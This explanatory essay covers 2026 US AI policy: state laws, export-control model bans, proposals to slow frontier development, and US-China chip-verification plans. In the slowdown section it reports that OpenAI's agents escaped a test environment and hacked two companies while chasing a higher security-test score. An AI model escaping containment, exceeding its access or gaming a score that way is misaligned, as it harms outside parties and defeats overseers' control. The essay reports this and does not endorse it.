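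States kept legislating. In September 2026 the main sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI published a joint statement through the New York State Assembly (2026), asking AI companies to agree on a common pace of development. A month later Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, according to The Next Web. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In December the technology commentator Michael Parekh wrote that federal law might become "a federal floor, not a ceiling", meaning that states could add stricter rules (*AI: Pacing 2.0*, 2026).

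While it opposed state safety laws, the Trump administration increased its own control over frontier models. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department used export controls to impose its 12 June ban on foreign users, which led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until 1 July. The government then restricted OpenAI's newest model too, as Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

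*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Companies cannot easily plan for it, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

In this case, fear of foreign rivals therefore led to more regulation. Anthropic's customers lost access to the two models for 19 days, two to four times the delay that a 2% increase in training costs would cause. Anthropic did not have to stop its research, however. If every lost week endangered the American lead, the race argument would count against the June ban as well as against safety laws. Officials have mostly used it against rules that protect the public from AI, and seldom against rules that keep AI from foreigners.

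### Proposals to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training as a result and Altman said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

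A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures and stresses that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

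In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies needed to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI companies built more slowly, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

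In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block risky training and limit how fast AI could build its own successors. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of that limit. But Amodei opposes a general pause, because he thinks that AI can be safe and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

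Amodei's plan depends on the size of the American lead. Two 81-day waits would use 162 days of a seven-month lead, leaving about 50. If the lead grew to between 12 and 24 months, as Anthropic thinks it could with stricter chip controls, it would cover four to nine such waits. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, almost nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. He accepts that competition with China limits regulation, but concludes that the United States should use export controls to gain time for safety rules.

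The plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The critics disagree with one another about what is wrong with it:

- Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that slowing down would help China. This would be true of waits that used up the lead, but much less so of testing and evaluators.
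- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the industry should not police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning when it asked everyone to slow down. A law with outside enforcement partly answers him, but Anthropic would still benefit from rules that kept competitors where they were.
- Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself.
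- Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a slightly better model becomes military domination. He also asks why America would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

Bauschard's objection is the hardest to answer. Having a model a few months ahead of its rivals has not yet given any country that kind of power, and an AI powerful enough to do so might be impossible to control.

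Every proposal also requires somebody to check what AI developers are doing, but some require much more checking than others:

| Proposal | Who would slow down | Does it use up the American lead? | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| State lawmakers' common pace | Companies that agree to it | Yes, if Chinese companies stay out | Each company's training |
| July letter | Nobody yet | No | Nothing yet, but it asks for tools to do the checking |
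| Amodei's law | American companies | Yes | American companies, through evaluators inside them |
| Joint American and Chinese limits | Both countries | Little, if both comply | Nearly all the AI chips in both countries |

### Talks with Beijing and the problem of hidden chips

Formal agreements on AI have so far required very little. The United States, China and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but its only binding commitment was to meet again. The US government has opposed a global pause, arguing that authoritarian states would ignore it, and the Chinese government has warned against any framework that would contain China's progress.

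The two governments are now talking somewhat more. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that they were considering official discussions on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. When Xi visited the United States in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed those steps. A hotline could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It can work no matter who is ahead and doesn't require either side to reveal where its chips are, which helps explain why it was easier to agree on than limits would be.

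The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more ambitious proposal in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan, explains how the United States and China could limit AI without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all into data centres that both sides could inspect. Monitoring equipment, which would take another year or two to develop, would show what each data centre was doing. Both countries would then raise the permitted level of AI together.

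By the plan's estimate, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and manufacturers' records would lead to many of the rest. A country cheating with the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, according to its calculations. This is one reason the plan is for both countries to keep advancing instead of stopping for good.

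A cheater with 1.5% of the chips China had at the end of 2025 would have about 28,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 17 months. It could therefore build a serious model, but it would fall far behind an unrestricted competitor.

Plan A would leave 28,000 chips hidden, but finding the other 98.5% would be difficult. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of chips smuggled into China is more than 45 times that number, so outside estimates are far too rough to check such a deal. Sales records would help least with smuggled chips, since they often lead only to a middleman abroad. Inspectors would need China's help to find those chips, and China would have to admit to having them.
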